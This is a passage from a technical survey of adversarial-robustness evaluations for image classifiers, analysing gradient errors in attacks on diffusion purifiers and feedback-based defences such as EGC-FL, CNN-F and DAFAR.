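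### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

In 2023, Lee and Kim showed how much the choice among these methods matters by attacking five defences on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that cleans in four rounds and pulls the image back towards the input as it denoises. DISCO uses a network that estimates the clean colour of each pixel from its surroundings. SODEF adds a layer based on a differential equation to an adversarially trained classifier, so it is not a purifier in the usual sense. The table leaves out the fifth defence, ADP, and covers the other four, along with a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising.

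| Defence | Weaker gradient | Robust accuracy | Better gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, no noise while denoising | Adjoint | 70.47% | Exact | 35.96% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Surrogate process | 24.06% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | Exact | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | Exact | 49.28% |

The second row is the clearest test of the adjoint method, because an exact gradient was available for comparison. Replacing the adjoint gradient with the exact one lowered robust accuracy by 34.5 points. SODEF's underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy alone, so SODEF appeared to add four points under the adjoint attack but actually lowered robust accuracy by more than four. DISCO's original evaluation used BPDA, although an attacker can differentiate DISCO directly.

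A surrogate process can also be too short, which weakens the attack. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% with 20 denoising steps in the surrogate, 50.12% with ten, and 62.93% with four. However, the most faithful surrogate does not always produce the strongest attack. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates against their own eight-round purifier and measured robust accuracy between 55.82% and 62.73%. The lowest figure came from a surrogate with only three rounds, so an attacker should try several surrogates and keep the one that reduces accuracy most.

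AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT against ADP as well as DiffPure. Against ADP, it left 59.53% robust accuracy, while PGD with EOT left 33.48%. For DiffPure, the gap widened as the purifier added more noise. Part of the gap may be because PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100. Another likely reason is that AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as the defence misclassifies it. When the purifier is random, that mistake may be due to chance, and the defence may classify the same image correctly on the next draw. Kang and colleagues therefore keep optimising images that have already fooled the defence.

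The later tests of ADBM, AMRM-Pure and NADD used the same number of steps and noise draws as Lee and Kim's PGD attack, but their gradients could still be wrong.

### DiffAttack's extra loss

Kang and colleagues approached the problem of vanishing gradients from another side. An ordinary attack gets its only signal from the classifier at the far end of the chain. DiffAttack adds a second signal from inside the purifier. During cleaning, each noise level occurs twice: once while the purifier adds noise and once while it removes it. Call the two images at level t x_t and x′_t. DiffAttack maximises

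L_class + λ · (average distance between x_t and x′_t over several levels t),

where L_class is the classifier's loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. Pushing the two images apart makes the purifier reconstruct the picture wrongly, which gives the classifier more chances to fail. The first images in the denoising phase are only a few network runs away from the input, so the gradient from them has little distance in which to vanish. Spreading the extra term evenly over the noise levels worked better than applying it only near the start or only near the end.

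DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under the adjoint attack and 46.88% under DiffAttack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a WideResNet-50-2 classifier, DiffAttack lowered it from 44.39% to 31.25%. The adjoint method is unavailable for a purifier with discrete steps. Robust accuracy for such a purifier was 75.00% under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that vanishing gradients had not been protecting the purifier, although these results seem to suggest they had. They ran plain AutoAttack on DiffPure with carefully checked exact gradients and no extra loss, and measured 48.05% after only ten steps. When they gave DiffAttack the same gradients, it did about as well as the plain attack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, and worse on ImageNet. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original DiffAttack figures for DiffPure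 still relied on adjoint gradients. DiffAttack's extra loss probably made up for poor gradients and helps little once the gradients are good.

The same result weakens Lee and Kim's criticism of AutoAttack, which seems to work well enough when its gradients are accurate and it averages over many noise draws (128 in this test).

### Errors in supposedly exact gradients

Kassis and colleagues examined earlier implementations of checkpointing for attacking diffusion purifiers and found faults in all of them. The attack still runs normally with these faults, but the measured robust accuracy is too high.

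The first fault is that many attacks averaged too few random noise draws, only 10 to 20, because their code ran them one after another. Kassis and colleagues estimated the gradient for one image 20 times and measured how much the estimates disagreed. The disagreement kept falling as they increased the number of draws per estimate, up to about 64. Ten draws are workable when time is short, but an attack meant to settle whether a defence works should use more.

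Mismatched time steps are harder to notice. A diffusion network takes the current time as an input, so code that reruns a step has to supply the same time as the original run. A widely used library stores the time in one number format while typical checkpointing code uses another, so the two times round differently and drift apart. In a test on one image, the resulting error was over 90% of the size of the correct gradient after about 30 steps and reached 100% at DiffPure's usual 100 steps. One image is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect, but using the same format in both places fixes the mismatch and has no downside.

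The rerun should also reproduce the original random numbers, so the attacker has to save them, or the seed that produced them, along with the images. This matters when later calculations depend on the noise, as they can in purifiers that use the input to guide denoising. It hardly matters in a plain diffusion purifier, because noise that the purifier only adds to the image does not affect the gradient of that step.

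Those guided purifiers cause a larger problem. In GDMP, the input x is both the starting point for cleaning and the target that every denoising step pulls the image toward. If each step computes the next image as F(current image, x), the attacker needs the gradient that flows back through the chain of images plus a separate contribution from x at every step. Basic checkpointing collects only the gradient through the chain. The pull is usually the gradient of the distance between the current image and the target, so the attacker also needs second derivatives, which standard software discards by default. For one image cleaned with GDMP's usual settings, leaving out these contributions produced an error more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.

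MimicDiffusion is the extreme case because it generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attack that ignores the guidance therefore has no gradient to follow. The published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, all 128 cleaned copies were classified correctly for only 2.73% of images. This test is much harsher than the original, so comparing the two figures overstates the drop, but even the majority label over the 128 copies was right for only 25.78% of images.

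Kassis and colleagues also compared their gradients with those of Liu and colleagues, who had used checkpointing too. The classifier was WideResNet-28-10 and the budget was 8/255. In the tests with 20 copies, an attack succeeded if the classifier misclassified at least one of the 20 cleaned copies of the final image.

| Purifier | Test | Liu and colleagues | Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
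| DiffPure | One cleaned copy | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | All of 20 copies correct | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| GDMP | All of 20 copies correct | 40.97% | 10.55% |

Kassis and colleagues used only ten noise draws per gradient in the 20-copy tests, so heavier averaging does not explain the lower figures there. They tested 256 images, so the sampling error is about three points, far less than the differences in the table.

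A stricter test checks ten cleaned copies of the image at every attack step and counts the attack as successful if the classifier gets any of them wrong. In this test, robust accuracy with a larger classifier fell to 17.19% for DiffPure and 7.03% for GDMP. These figures are relevant to systems where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. They are not directly comparable to single-copy figures, because the success criterion differs as well as the gradient.

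Against DiffPure with one cleaned copy, the exact gradient had no clear advantage over Lee and Kim's surrogate. When Kassis and colleagues had ten copies vote on the label, robust accuracy was 43.75% under the surrogate and 39.45% under the exact gradient. Against GDMP with one copy, exact gradients lowered robust accuracy to 19.53%, about five points below Lee and Kim's figure. A surrogate is thus a reasonable first attack on a plain diffusion purifier, but attacking a guided one requires the full gradient.

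Anyone writing such an attack can use the same check as Kassis and colleagues. During backpropagation, they compared each recomputed image with the one saved during the forward pass. The two should match exactly, and if they do not, the gradient is for a different computation.

### When the purifier is an optimisation loop

Some purifiers clean an image by test-time optimisation: they choose an objective G that is low for ordinary-looking images and reduce it by gradient descent. The loop starts at z₀ = x and repeats

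z_(t+1) = z_t − η ∇G(z_t)

for T rounds, where η is the step size. The classifier then sees z_T. An attacker needs to know how a small change to x affects z_T.

Suppose z_t changes by a small amount δ. The inner gradient ∇G(z_t) then changes by H_t δ, where H_t is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of G at z_t. The next image therefore changes by

δ − η H_t δ = (I − η H_t) δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Every round contributes one such factor, and backpropagation applies them in reverse order:

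∇ₓ L = (I − η H₀)(I − η H₁) … (I − η H_(T−1)) · ∇L at z_T.

One round multiplies a change by 1 − ηh along a direction in which G has curvature h. If G is flat in that direction, h is zero and the perturbation doesn't change. If G is curved enough for ηh to be close to 1, the loop removes almost all of the perturbation. If h is negative, or ηh is greater than 2, the loop amplifies it. The attacker doesn't have to compute the full matrix H, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, because backpropagation only needs H's product with one vector at a time.

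These factors are easy to lose by accident. If the software treats the inner gradient as a constant, every H disappears, every factor becomes I, and the computed gradient is just ∇L at z_T. The attack is then identity BPDA, even though the person running it may believe that it differentiates through the whole loop.

An example with two neighbouring pixels, a and b, shows the damage. Let G = ½(a − b)², which penalises differences between them, and let η = 0.4. One round replaces a with 0.6a + 0.4b, and b with 0.4a + 0.6b. Raising both pixels equally is the flat direction, and each round multiplies that change by 1. Moving them apart is the steep direction, and each round multiplies their difference by 0.2, so three rounds leave 0.2³ = 0.008 of it.

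Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 5 for each unit of a after cleaning and falls by 4 for each unit of b. The two gradients are then:

| | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | PGD's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner gradient treated as constant | 5 | −4 | Raise a, lower b |
| True gradient through three rounds | 0.536 | 0.464 | Raise both |

The attack starts from a = b = 0.5 with a budget of 0.03. The wrong gradient moves the pixels to 0.53 and 0.47, but the purifier brings them back to 0.50024 and 0.49976, and the loss rises by about 0.002. The true gradient moves both pixels to 0.53, where the purifier leaves them, and the loss rises by 0.03, roughly 14 times as much. An evaluator using the wrong gradient would conclude that the purifier works. More attack steps would not help, because each would point in the same useless direction.

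You can catch this mistake by fixing the random numbers, changing the input slightly, and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. Raising a by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.00536, as the true gradient predicts, while the wrong gradient predicts an increase of 0.05.

In PyTorch, a common neural network library, this mistake happens by default, because the function that computes the inner gradient returns a result disconnected from the attacker's calculation unless the programmer sets the create_graph option. *TARO* warns that EOT does not fix this, since averaging many incomplete gradients gives another incomplete gradient. Loops with more complex update rules have the same problem, because the update still depends on the inner gradient.

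Even correct software fails on loops like the one in AMRM-Pure, which moves each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the inner gradient. A tiny change to the image almost never flips a sign, so the exact derivative of that move is zero and every factor is again I. The attacker then has to replace the sign with a smooth function in the backward pass, using BPDA for that one operation and exact gradients for the rest.

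### CLIPure: from 91.1% to zero

CLIPure shows that a detached inner gradient can make a defence look much more robust than it is. It cleans images by test-time optimisation using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One version optimises a similarity score in CLIP's internal representation, and the other uses a diffusion-based objective. Their published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, were 91.1% and 88.0%. An appendix to *TARO* reports that both fell to 0.0% in a new test that used the same type of attack and the same budget but kept the inner loop differentiable.

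The 0.0% for CLIPure seems fair, unless the team that tested it used the wrong settings. The new figures come from the team behind a competing defence, which would normally be a reason for caution, but a successful adversarial example is easy to verify, and an error in an attacker's gradient makes a defence look stronger.

The standard AutoAttack suite includes an attack that uses no gradients, so a detached loop should not have affected it. If the original evaluation ran the full suite, that attack must also have failed on most images, even though each had an adversarial example within the budget. Evidently, gradient-free attacks can't be relied on to find the adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss against this kind of defence.

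The evaluation in *TARO* has a related weakness. Its main robust accuracy, 88.27%, was measured against an attack that uses a one-step approximation to the gradient of the cleaning loop. Under AutoAttack with EOT through the full loop, robust accuracy was 71.09% on a sample of 128 images.

### Checks to run on any claim

A few comparisons can expose a bad evaluation even if nobody has found the error in the code. Some are based on the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Failing one is strong evidence that the attack behind the published figure was too weak, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that the attack was strong enough.

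A good first check is to compare a one-step attack with a many-step attack, using the same gradient code, budget and number of noise draws. The many-step attack can take smaller steps and adjust its direction, so it should never do worse. If it does, its gradients or step size are probably wrong. The next check is to keep adding steps until robust accuracy stops falling. Ten steps were far too few against the compression codec CRDR.

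The next check is to raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 128/255 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. The images are then identical, so accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes cannot stay above 10%, apart from chance variation. At 255/255 the attacker can replace any image with a picture of something else, and accuracy should be practically zero. If an attack leaves accuracy at 30% with a budget of 128/255, it is weaker than simply turning every image grey.

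A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack or a label-only attack, which sees only the predicted label, because the white-box attacker has more information. Croce and colleagues found defences where it did worse. A label-only attack reduced one defence's robust accuracy from the published 79.2% to 66.6%, and a transfer attack from the underlying classifier reduced SODEF's from 57.76% to 52.2%. SODEF's original transfer test used AutoAttack, which returns the original image whenever it fails on the surrogate, so most of the test images carried no perturbation. Croce and colleagues instead used a PGD variant that perturbs every image as strongly as it can.

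This check misses some large errors. In tests by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure had about 83% robust accuracy against two attacks that only query the model, and 70.64% against the adjoint attack. The adjoint attack was stronger, as expected, but the 70.64% figure was still more than 20 points too high.

Finally, an adaptive attack should be at least as strong as one that ignores the defence, and an attack with exact gradients should be at least as strong as BPDA. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purifiers, included a baseline meant to use full gradients. Under the strict test with ten copies at every step, that baseline left DiffPure with 36.91% robust accuracy, while BPDA, as run by Kassis and colleagues, left 32.81%. With 256 images the difference could be chance, but exact gradients should have lowered accuracy much further than BPDA did. Kassis and colleagues traced the problem to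 the baseline's code, which applied gradients meant for large denoising steps to images saved from small ones. After correction, the full-gradient attack left 17.19%.

An evaluator who has run all these attacks should count an image as broken if any of them succeeds on it. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should retest each success with fresh random numbers.

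## Feedback built into the cleaning network

*Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Yuan and He, 2020) combines cleaning, an ensemble and a feedback loop in a single network. The defence, EGC-FL, cleans an image in several rounds, each of which receives the result of the previous one. During training, the network learns how to use this feedback, and it then applies the same rule to every image, whereas closed-loop control and similar methods solve a new optimisation problem for each input.

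On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Yuan and He reported 91.65% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy of 88.61% under PGD and 85.77% under BPDA. The robust accuracies are almost certainly too high, as other results in the same paper show. The reported robust accuracies would still put this 2020 defence more than ten points ahead of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, which has 75.28%.

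### How EGC-FL cleans an image

An image first passes through a convolutional layer and then through what Yuan and He call a transformed deadzone layer. This layer applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. In ordinary photographs a few coefficients are large, mostly those of broad, smooth patterns, and the rest are close to zero. The deadzone sets every coefficient c between −T and T to zero and leaves the others alone:

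η(c) = 0 if |c| ≤ T, and η(c) = c otherwise.

The result, X̃, has lost fine detail along with some of the attack. A generator network G then tries to restore the original image in rounds. In each round it receives X̃ together with its own previous output, X̄ₖ:

X̄ₖ₊₁ = G(W[V(X̃), U(X̄ₖ)])

U, V and W are small convolutional networks that bring the two inputs into a common form, and the square brackets mean that one is stacked on the other. Every round uses the same weights, so an operator can run more or fewer rounds without retraining.

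Each round yields another estimate of the original image. A fusion network, Γ, merges the estimates one at a time into a running result, X̂ₖ:

X̂ₖ₊₁ = Γ(X̂ₖ, X̄ₖ)

The classifier receives the fused image, so the ensemble consists of successive outputs of one network, which are far less independent than the outputs of separately trained models. A perturbation that causes an error in G's output in one round is likely to do so in the next, especially since every round takes X̃ as input again. Reusing X̃ stops the image from drifting away from the input, but it also feeds whatever survived the deadzone directly into every round.

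Yuan and He trained all these parts together, with three rounds of cleaning, on images that they had attacked with PGD. The loss gives equal weight to three terms:

- the squared difference between the features that VGG-19, a standard image network, computes from the fused image and from the original;
- the squared pixel difference between G's output and the original;
- the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction for the fused image and the correct label.

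Yuan and He call the pixel term an adversarial loss, but its formula is an ordinary reconstruction error, without a GAN's competing network. The cross-entropy term probably matters most for robustness, because it trains the cleaner to make this particular classifier label attacked images correctly. EGC-FL is in effect adversarial training applied to the cleaner instead of the classifier, so its builder still has to choose an attack in advance. Yuan and He do not say whether they computed the training attacks through the cleaner or only through the classifier. If they used only the classifier, the cleaner learned to undo perturbations that no adaptive attacker would use.

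A second round of cleaning could help because G can compare its earlier guess with X̃ and correct it. They argue instead that strong attacks build up their noise iteratively, so removing it must take several rounds too. That doesn't follow, because PGD ends with a single perturbation however many steps it takes.

### Does the deadzone remove the attack?

The case for the deadzone layer treats the attack as white noise, meaning random changes that are unrelated from one pixel to the next. The cosine transform spreads white noise evenly over all coefficients. Most coefficients of a photograph are near zero, so most of the noise should land where the deadzone will erase it. Writing a for the attack's contribution to a coefficient c, Yuan and He put this as

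η(c + a) = η(c) + η(a) ≈ η(c).

The equality is wrong, because a deadzone does not treat a sum as it treats the parts. Four cases show what it really does:

| Original coefficient | Attack | Output without attack | Output with attack | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3T | +0.2T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9T | +0.2T | 0 | 1.1T | +1.1T |
| 1.1T | −0.2T | 1.1T | 0 | −1.1T |
| 3T | +0.2T | 3T | 3.2T | +0.2T |

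Only the top row behaves as the formula predicts. In the second row, the deadzone would remove either the coefficient or the attack on its own, but together they add up to 1.1T and pass through unchanged. The 0.2T attack therefore changes the output by 1.1T, five and a half times its own size. When the coefficient is large, the deadzone doesn't reduce the attack.

The white-noise assumption is no safer, since attackers choose their perturbations. In the 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG uses, moving each pixel value up or down by ε at random changes a typical coefficient by about ε. If the attacker instead matches the signs to one wave pattern, that pattern's coefficient changes by 6.5ε to 8ε, depending on the pattern. An attacker can therefore concentrate the whole perturbation in coefficients that are already large, or raise those just below the threshold above it.

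Yuan and He compared the energy of the attack noise before and after the layer on 860 test images and found a large reduction. This is reasonable evidence that the layer weakens ordinary attack noise, but it could be much less effective against a perturbation designed to get past the deadzone.

Like rounding, the deadzone produces misleading gradients. Its slope is zero inside the zone, so plain PGD gets no signal from a coefficient of 0.9T, even though a small push there would do the most damage. BPDA avoids this by replacing the deadzone with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. It can use exact gradients for the rest of EGC-FL, which consists of ordinary neural networks.

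When Yuan and He removed the cosine transform in one ablation, accuracy fell by six to nine points, to 79.32% under FGSM, 79.35% under PGD and 79.62% under BPDA. The transform evidently helps, but it is odd that accuracy under a single-step attack was within a third of a point of accuracy under two much stronger ones.

### Checking the reported robustness

Yuan and He deserve credit for unrolling the feedback loops in their white-box tests, so that the attacker had access to the entire defence, including the number of rounds. This rules out the crudest mistake, which is to attack the classifier alone. It does not guarantee a useful gradient, and a comparison with their transfer attacks suggests that the attacker didn't have one. For the transfer attacks they computed perturbations on a substitute classifier, at the same budget. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

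| Attack | No defence, white-box | No defence, transfer | EGC-FL, white-box | EGC-FL, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.89% | 63.21% | 88.51% | 79.09% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 38.71% | 88.61% | 82.78% |

Without a defence, full knowledge of the target helps the attacker by more than 30 points, but with EGC-FL it seems to weaken the attack. A white-box attacker can also use the transfer perturbations, so the true robust accuracy cannot be above 79.09%, apart from sampling error. The paper's results therefore rule out 88.61% as the true robust accuracy, and also 85.77% if that figure belongs to the same trained network.

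The more sophisticated white-box attacks are also no more effective. Accuracy was 88.51% under FGSM, 88.61% under PGD, and 90.03% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The gap between FGSM and PGD is too small to mean anything by itself, but it shows that PGD's ten steps did no better than FGSM's one. On the undefended classifier, accuracy fell from 31.89% under FGSM to zero under PGD.

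The baseline attack also used few steps, ten of 1/255 each. Starting from the original image, a pixel value that moves the wrong way twice can end up at most 6/255 in the right direction, short of the 8/255 allowed. Yuan and He also ran longer attacks, which lowered accuracy significantly before it levelled off at around 50 steps. So 88.61% is not the lowest accuracy in their PGD tests, and the levelling off is reassuring only if the gradients were reliable.

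The EGC-FL paper also describes the method as robust to very large perturbations, and tests budgets up to 0.3, or about 77/255. That is enough to turn every pixel value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey, which would erase most of the image in most photographs. Accuracy that stays high at this budget suggests that the attack is failing.

The results on SVHN, at a budget of 12/255, are somewhat more believable. Accuracy under PGD was 76.67%, well below accuracy under both FGSM and the transfer attacks, as expected. However, accuracy under FGSM was 94.10%, slightly higher than the 94.00% without any attack. Yuan and He suggest that attacked images lead to more diverse estimates, which help the network reconstruct the original. A simpler reading is that the attack failed, since an attacker can always do at least as well by leaving the image alone. The perturbation may also have revealed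 the correct label, because FGSM uses that label to compute its step, and a network trained on such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them.

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of EGC-FL. Some of its robustness is probably real, because it was trained on attacked images, but there is no good reason yet to think it does better than ordinary adversarial training.

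### Why the second loop seemed to help so much

The most striking result in the paper concerns the feedback itself. Yuan and He varied the number of loops on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under three attacks. The last column repeats the figures from their main experiments:

| Attack | One loop | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.64% | 78.04% | 78.15% | 78.31% | 88.51% |
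| PGD | 78.46% | 85.36% | 86.25% | 86.55% | 88.61% |
| BPDA | 19.40% | 79.12% | 79.28% | 79.79% | 85.77% |

Under BPDA, the second loop added almost 60 points, and the next two together added less than one. Yuan and He conclude that it takes more than one loop to fully destroy the attack pattern.

The numbers need some care because no column matches the main results, and the FGSM row is ten points lower even with four loops. A separate ablation without feedback gives 78.46% under PGD and 19.37% under BPDA, in line with the one-loop column, but it gives 77.12% under FGSM, where the one-loop column has 57.64%. Either the settings differed in a way the paper doesn't report, or one of the tables contains an error. One of the BPDA experiments used a budget of 12/255, and a larger budget could account for some of the lower figures, but not for why the ablation and the one-loop column disagree only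 under FGSM.

The networks with and without feedback may also differ in training. According to a note beside the 85.77% result, it involved additional adversarial training. This may refer only to the PGD examples on which the cleaner always trains. But if the network without feedback had less of this training, part of the 66-point gap between 19.37% and 85.77% is not due to feedback.

Even so, PGD missed adversarial examples for more than half of the images on the one-loop network, leaving accuracy at 78.46% where BPDA reduced it to 19.40%. The networks with more loops contain the same layers, including the deadzone, so PGD's figures for them are no more reliable.

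One explanation for the jump is that the second loop really cleans better, since G then has an earlier estimate to improve on. G also trained with three loops, so its first output never had to be a finished image. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) noted a similar effect in an earlier feedback network trained only to classify, which performed rather poorly until its last step. If G's first output is unfinished for this reason, the one-loop result understates what a cleaner trained for a single pass could do and makes the feedback look more useful than it is.

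The other explanation is that the second loop made BPDA's gradient worse. How plausible this is depends on what BPDA replaced, which Yuan and He do not specify. If they treated the entire cleaner as the identity, each extra loop could make that approximation worse. If they replaced only the deadzone, the explanation is weaker, because the deadzone runs once, before the loop begins, so extra loops do not repeat the approximation. But exact gradients can also mislead an attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents severe gradient masking in classifiers behind a fully differentiable convolutional front end, even though the front end had no component, such as JPEG compression, that would normally explain it.

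The results in the table favour the gradient explanation, because BPDA seems to have stopped working properly once the second loop was added. It was 38 points stronger than FGSM with one loop but about a point weaker with two or more. Better cleaning alone should make both attacks less effective, but it doesn't obviously explain why an iterative attack would lose its whole advantage over a single-step one.

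An experiment could separate the two explanations, using one trained network, one set of images and one budget:

1. Attack the one-loop version with BPDA and save every perturbation that works.
2. Give the same images, unchanged, to the two-loop version. Any that still fool the classifier count against it, and finding them takes no gradient through the second loop.
3. Continue the attack on the two-loop version from these images and from random starting points. Use several hundred steps, exact gradients through both loops, and a stand-in for the deadzone only.
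4. Train a new cleaner with a single loop and attack it in the same way.

If accuracy in step 3 falls to about 19%, the second loop was mainly making adversarial examples harder to find. If accuracy stays close to 79% however long the attack runs, the second loop does clean better, and the cleaner from step 4 shows how much of the gain depends on feedback.

An evaluator can also use the saved perturbations to look for gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) does this for an unrelated defence by plotting the classifier's loss over a plane through an image. One axis points towards a known adversarial example, and the other is a random direction at right angles to it. For that defence, the surface was full of spikes and local minima in which gradient attacks get stuck. For EGC-FL, the evaluator could use a perturbation that survived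 step 2 and plot the surface with one loop and with two. If the surface is smooth with one loop but jagged with two, that would support the gradient explanation.

### CNN-F: feedback inside the classifier

EGC-FL keeps the cleaner and the classifier separate. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built the feedback into the classifier's own layers. Their network, CNN-F, works as follows:

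1. The first few layers turn the image into features, h.
2. The remaining layers classify h in the usual way. The network records which units were active and which position won each pooling step.
3. A generative model runs these layers in reverse. Starting from the scores for all the classes, and using the recorded choices, it produces the features g that it would expect for such a prediction.
4. The network moves h a little towards g, adjusts its later layers in the same way, and classifies again.

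The update in the last step is h ← h + η(g − h). With η = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, a feature h of 2.0 moves to 1.9 if the generative model predicts g = 1.0. In later rounds, units that receive negative feedback pass on negative inputs instead of positive ones.

The aim is self-consistency, a state in which the label, the recorded choices and the features are each the most probable given the other two. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with these modified units computes the generative model's label probabilities. The theorem does not guarantee that the classifier will resist attacks.

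The feedback in this design starts from the classifier's prediction, so if an attack has already made the classifier confidently label a cat as a dog, the generative model will produce features of a dog. Huang and colleagues feed back the scores for every class instead of only the winning label, which gives the correct class some chance to recover if it is a close second. This would not help much against an attack that makes the wrong class win by a wide margin.

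For the CIFAR-10 tests, they trained a small WideResNet on PGD examples, with and without two rounds of feedback. They then attacked CNN-F in two ways: by targeting the output of the first pass, before any feedback, and by targeting the final output through all the unrolled rounds. Besides PGD, they used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points and so needs no backpropagation. The budget was 8/255, and each figure is an average over three training runs:

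| Model | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, all rounds | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 79.09% | 42.31% | 42.31% | 66.61% | 66.61% |
| CNN-F, last round's prediction | 78.68% | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% |
| CNN-F, average over rounds | 80.27% | 48.72% | 55.02% | 71.56% | 58.83% |

Huang and colleagues took the lowest figure in each row, which gives feedback a gain of about 6.5 points. They acknowledge that attacking through all rounds was usually weaker than attacking the first pass, because the modified units have no usable gradient, so the attack has to approximate it, and because unrolling makes the network much deeper. This explanation is sound, but it means that nobody has yet attacked the complete CNN-F with a reliable gradient. With other training settings, the difference between the two attacks was far larger. In one case,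 PGD left 44.60% accuracy when it targeted the first pass and 68.76% when it targeted the whole network.

The SPSA results are more worrying. SPSA does not depend on backpropagation, so neither the approximated units nor the extra depth should affect it in the same way. When it attacked the complete networks, accuracy was 66.61% without feedback and 51.46% with feedback when the last round decided the label, a drop of about 15 points. When the rounds were averaged, the drop was about eight points.

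SPSA was also 24 points weaker than PGD on the ordinary network but only two points weaker on CNN-F. If a PGD attack with good gradients were 24 points stronger than SPSA on CNN-F too, the robust accuracy of CNN-F would be around 27%, well below the 42.31% of the network without feedback. The 27% is a rough extrapolation, and the gap may differ between networks, but it makes the reported gain look doubtful.

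On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, a single round of feedback had a smaller effect. With a budget of 0.1, it raised the lowest accuracy from 77.09% to between 78.34% and 79.55%, and SPSA was not especially damaging to CNN-F. In another experiment on the same dataset, CNN-F corrected more and more of its predictions over five rounds of feedback. This improvement is unsurprising, because the perturbations had targeted the first pass.

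Huang and colleagues suggest choosing a version of CNN-F based on the attacks an operator expects. They suggest favoring a high score against attacks through all rounds if attackers cannot access the intermediate outputs. This advice is risky because a version can get a high score by having gradients that are less useful to the attack. No independent re-evaluation of CNN-F seems to have appeared.

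### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience. Each level of the brain's visual system predicts the activity of the level below it, and the errors in those predictions then correct the higher level. Choksi and colleagues added feedback of this kind to two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They froze the original weights and trained only the feedback connections, which learned to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above on ordinary images. At prediction time, the activity e of each layer changes in steps:

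new e = β · (signal from below) + λ · (prediction from above) + (1 − β − λ) · e − α · (gradient of the reconstruction error)

With the default settings of β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the feedback has little influence. If an attack changes the signal from below to 1.0 while the layer above keeps predicting 0.2, the activity settles at (0.8 · 1.0 + 0.1 · 0.2)/0.9, or about 0.91 (ignoring the small gradient term). The feedback has moved it only a ninth of the way towards the prediction. The image never changes, so the perturbation enters again at every step. In a full network, the signal from below would also change as lower layers adjust. Choksi and colleagues tuned the settings further in some experiments.

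With random Gaussian noise on the images, both classifiers became more accurate from step to step, though they lost a little accuracy on clean images. The reconstructions also moved closer to the noise-free originals, although the feedback connections were never trained on noisy images. The feedback does remove noise, but random noise is a much easier test than an attack. Choksi and colleagues also report better robustness to adversarial attacks. Checking that claim requires differentiating through the whole sequence of steps, including the last term, which is already a gradient.

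*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) moves the feedback loop back in front of the classifier. A predictive-coding network first tries to restore the attacked image to its original form, and an ordinary network then classifies the result. Much like EGC-FL, this is a purifier with an internal loop, and the same questions about gradients apply.

### DAFAR: feedback as an alarm

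Feedback can also help detect attacks. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) attaches a decoder D to the classifier's feature layers E and rebuilds each input x from the classifier's features as D(E(x)). A detector, which is a small autoencoder trained on the reconstruction errors of ordinary images, then scores the difference between x and the rebuilt image. If the score is too high, DAFAR rejects the input. Otherwise it classifies the rebuilt image instead of the original.

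The reasoning is that a strong attack must disturb the classifier's features, which the decoder turns into a visible error. A weak attack may cause too little error for the detector to notice, but rebuilding the image should destroy the attack. Measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, support the claim about features. Gaussian noise with a strength of 0.3 moved the features by an average distance of 36, while FGSM and PGD at 0.3 moved them by 103 and 96.

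In tests with FGSM, DAFAR detected every attacked MNIST image and falsely rejected 0.16% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 it detected every attacked image at most attack strengths but missed some at the lowest, and it falsely rejected 3.49% of ordinary images. Detection and rebuilding together gave nearly 100% accuracy on an even mix of ordinary and PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the mix included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

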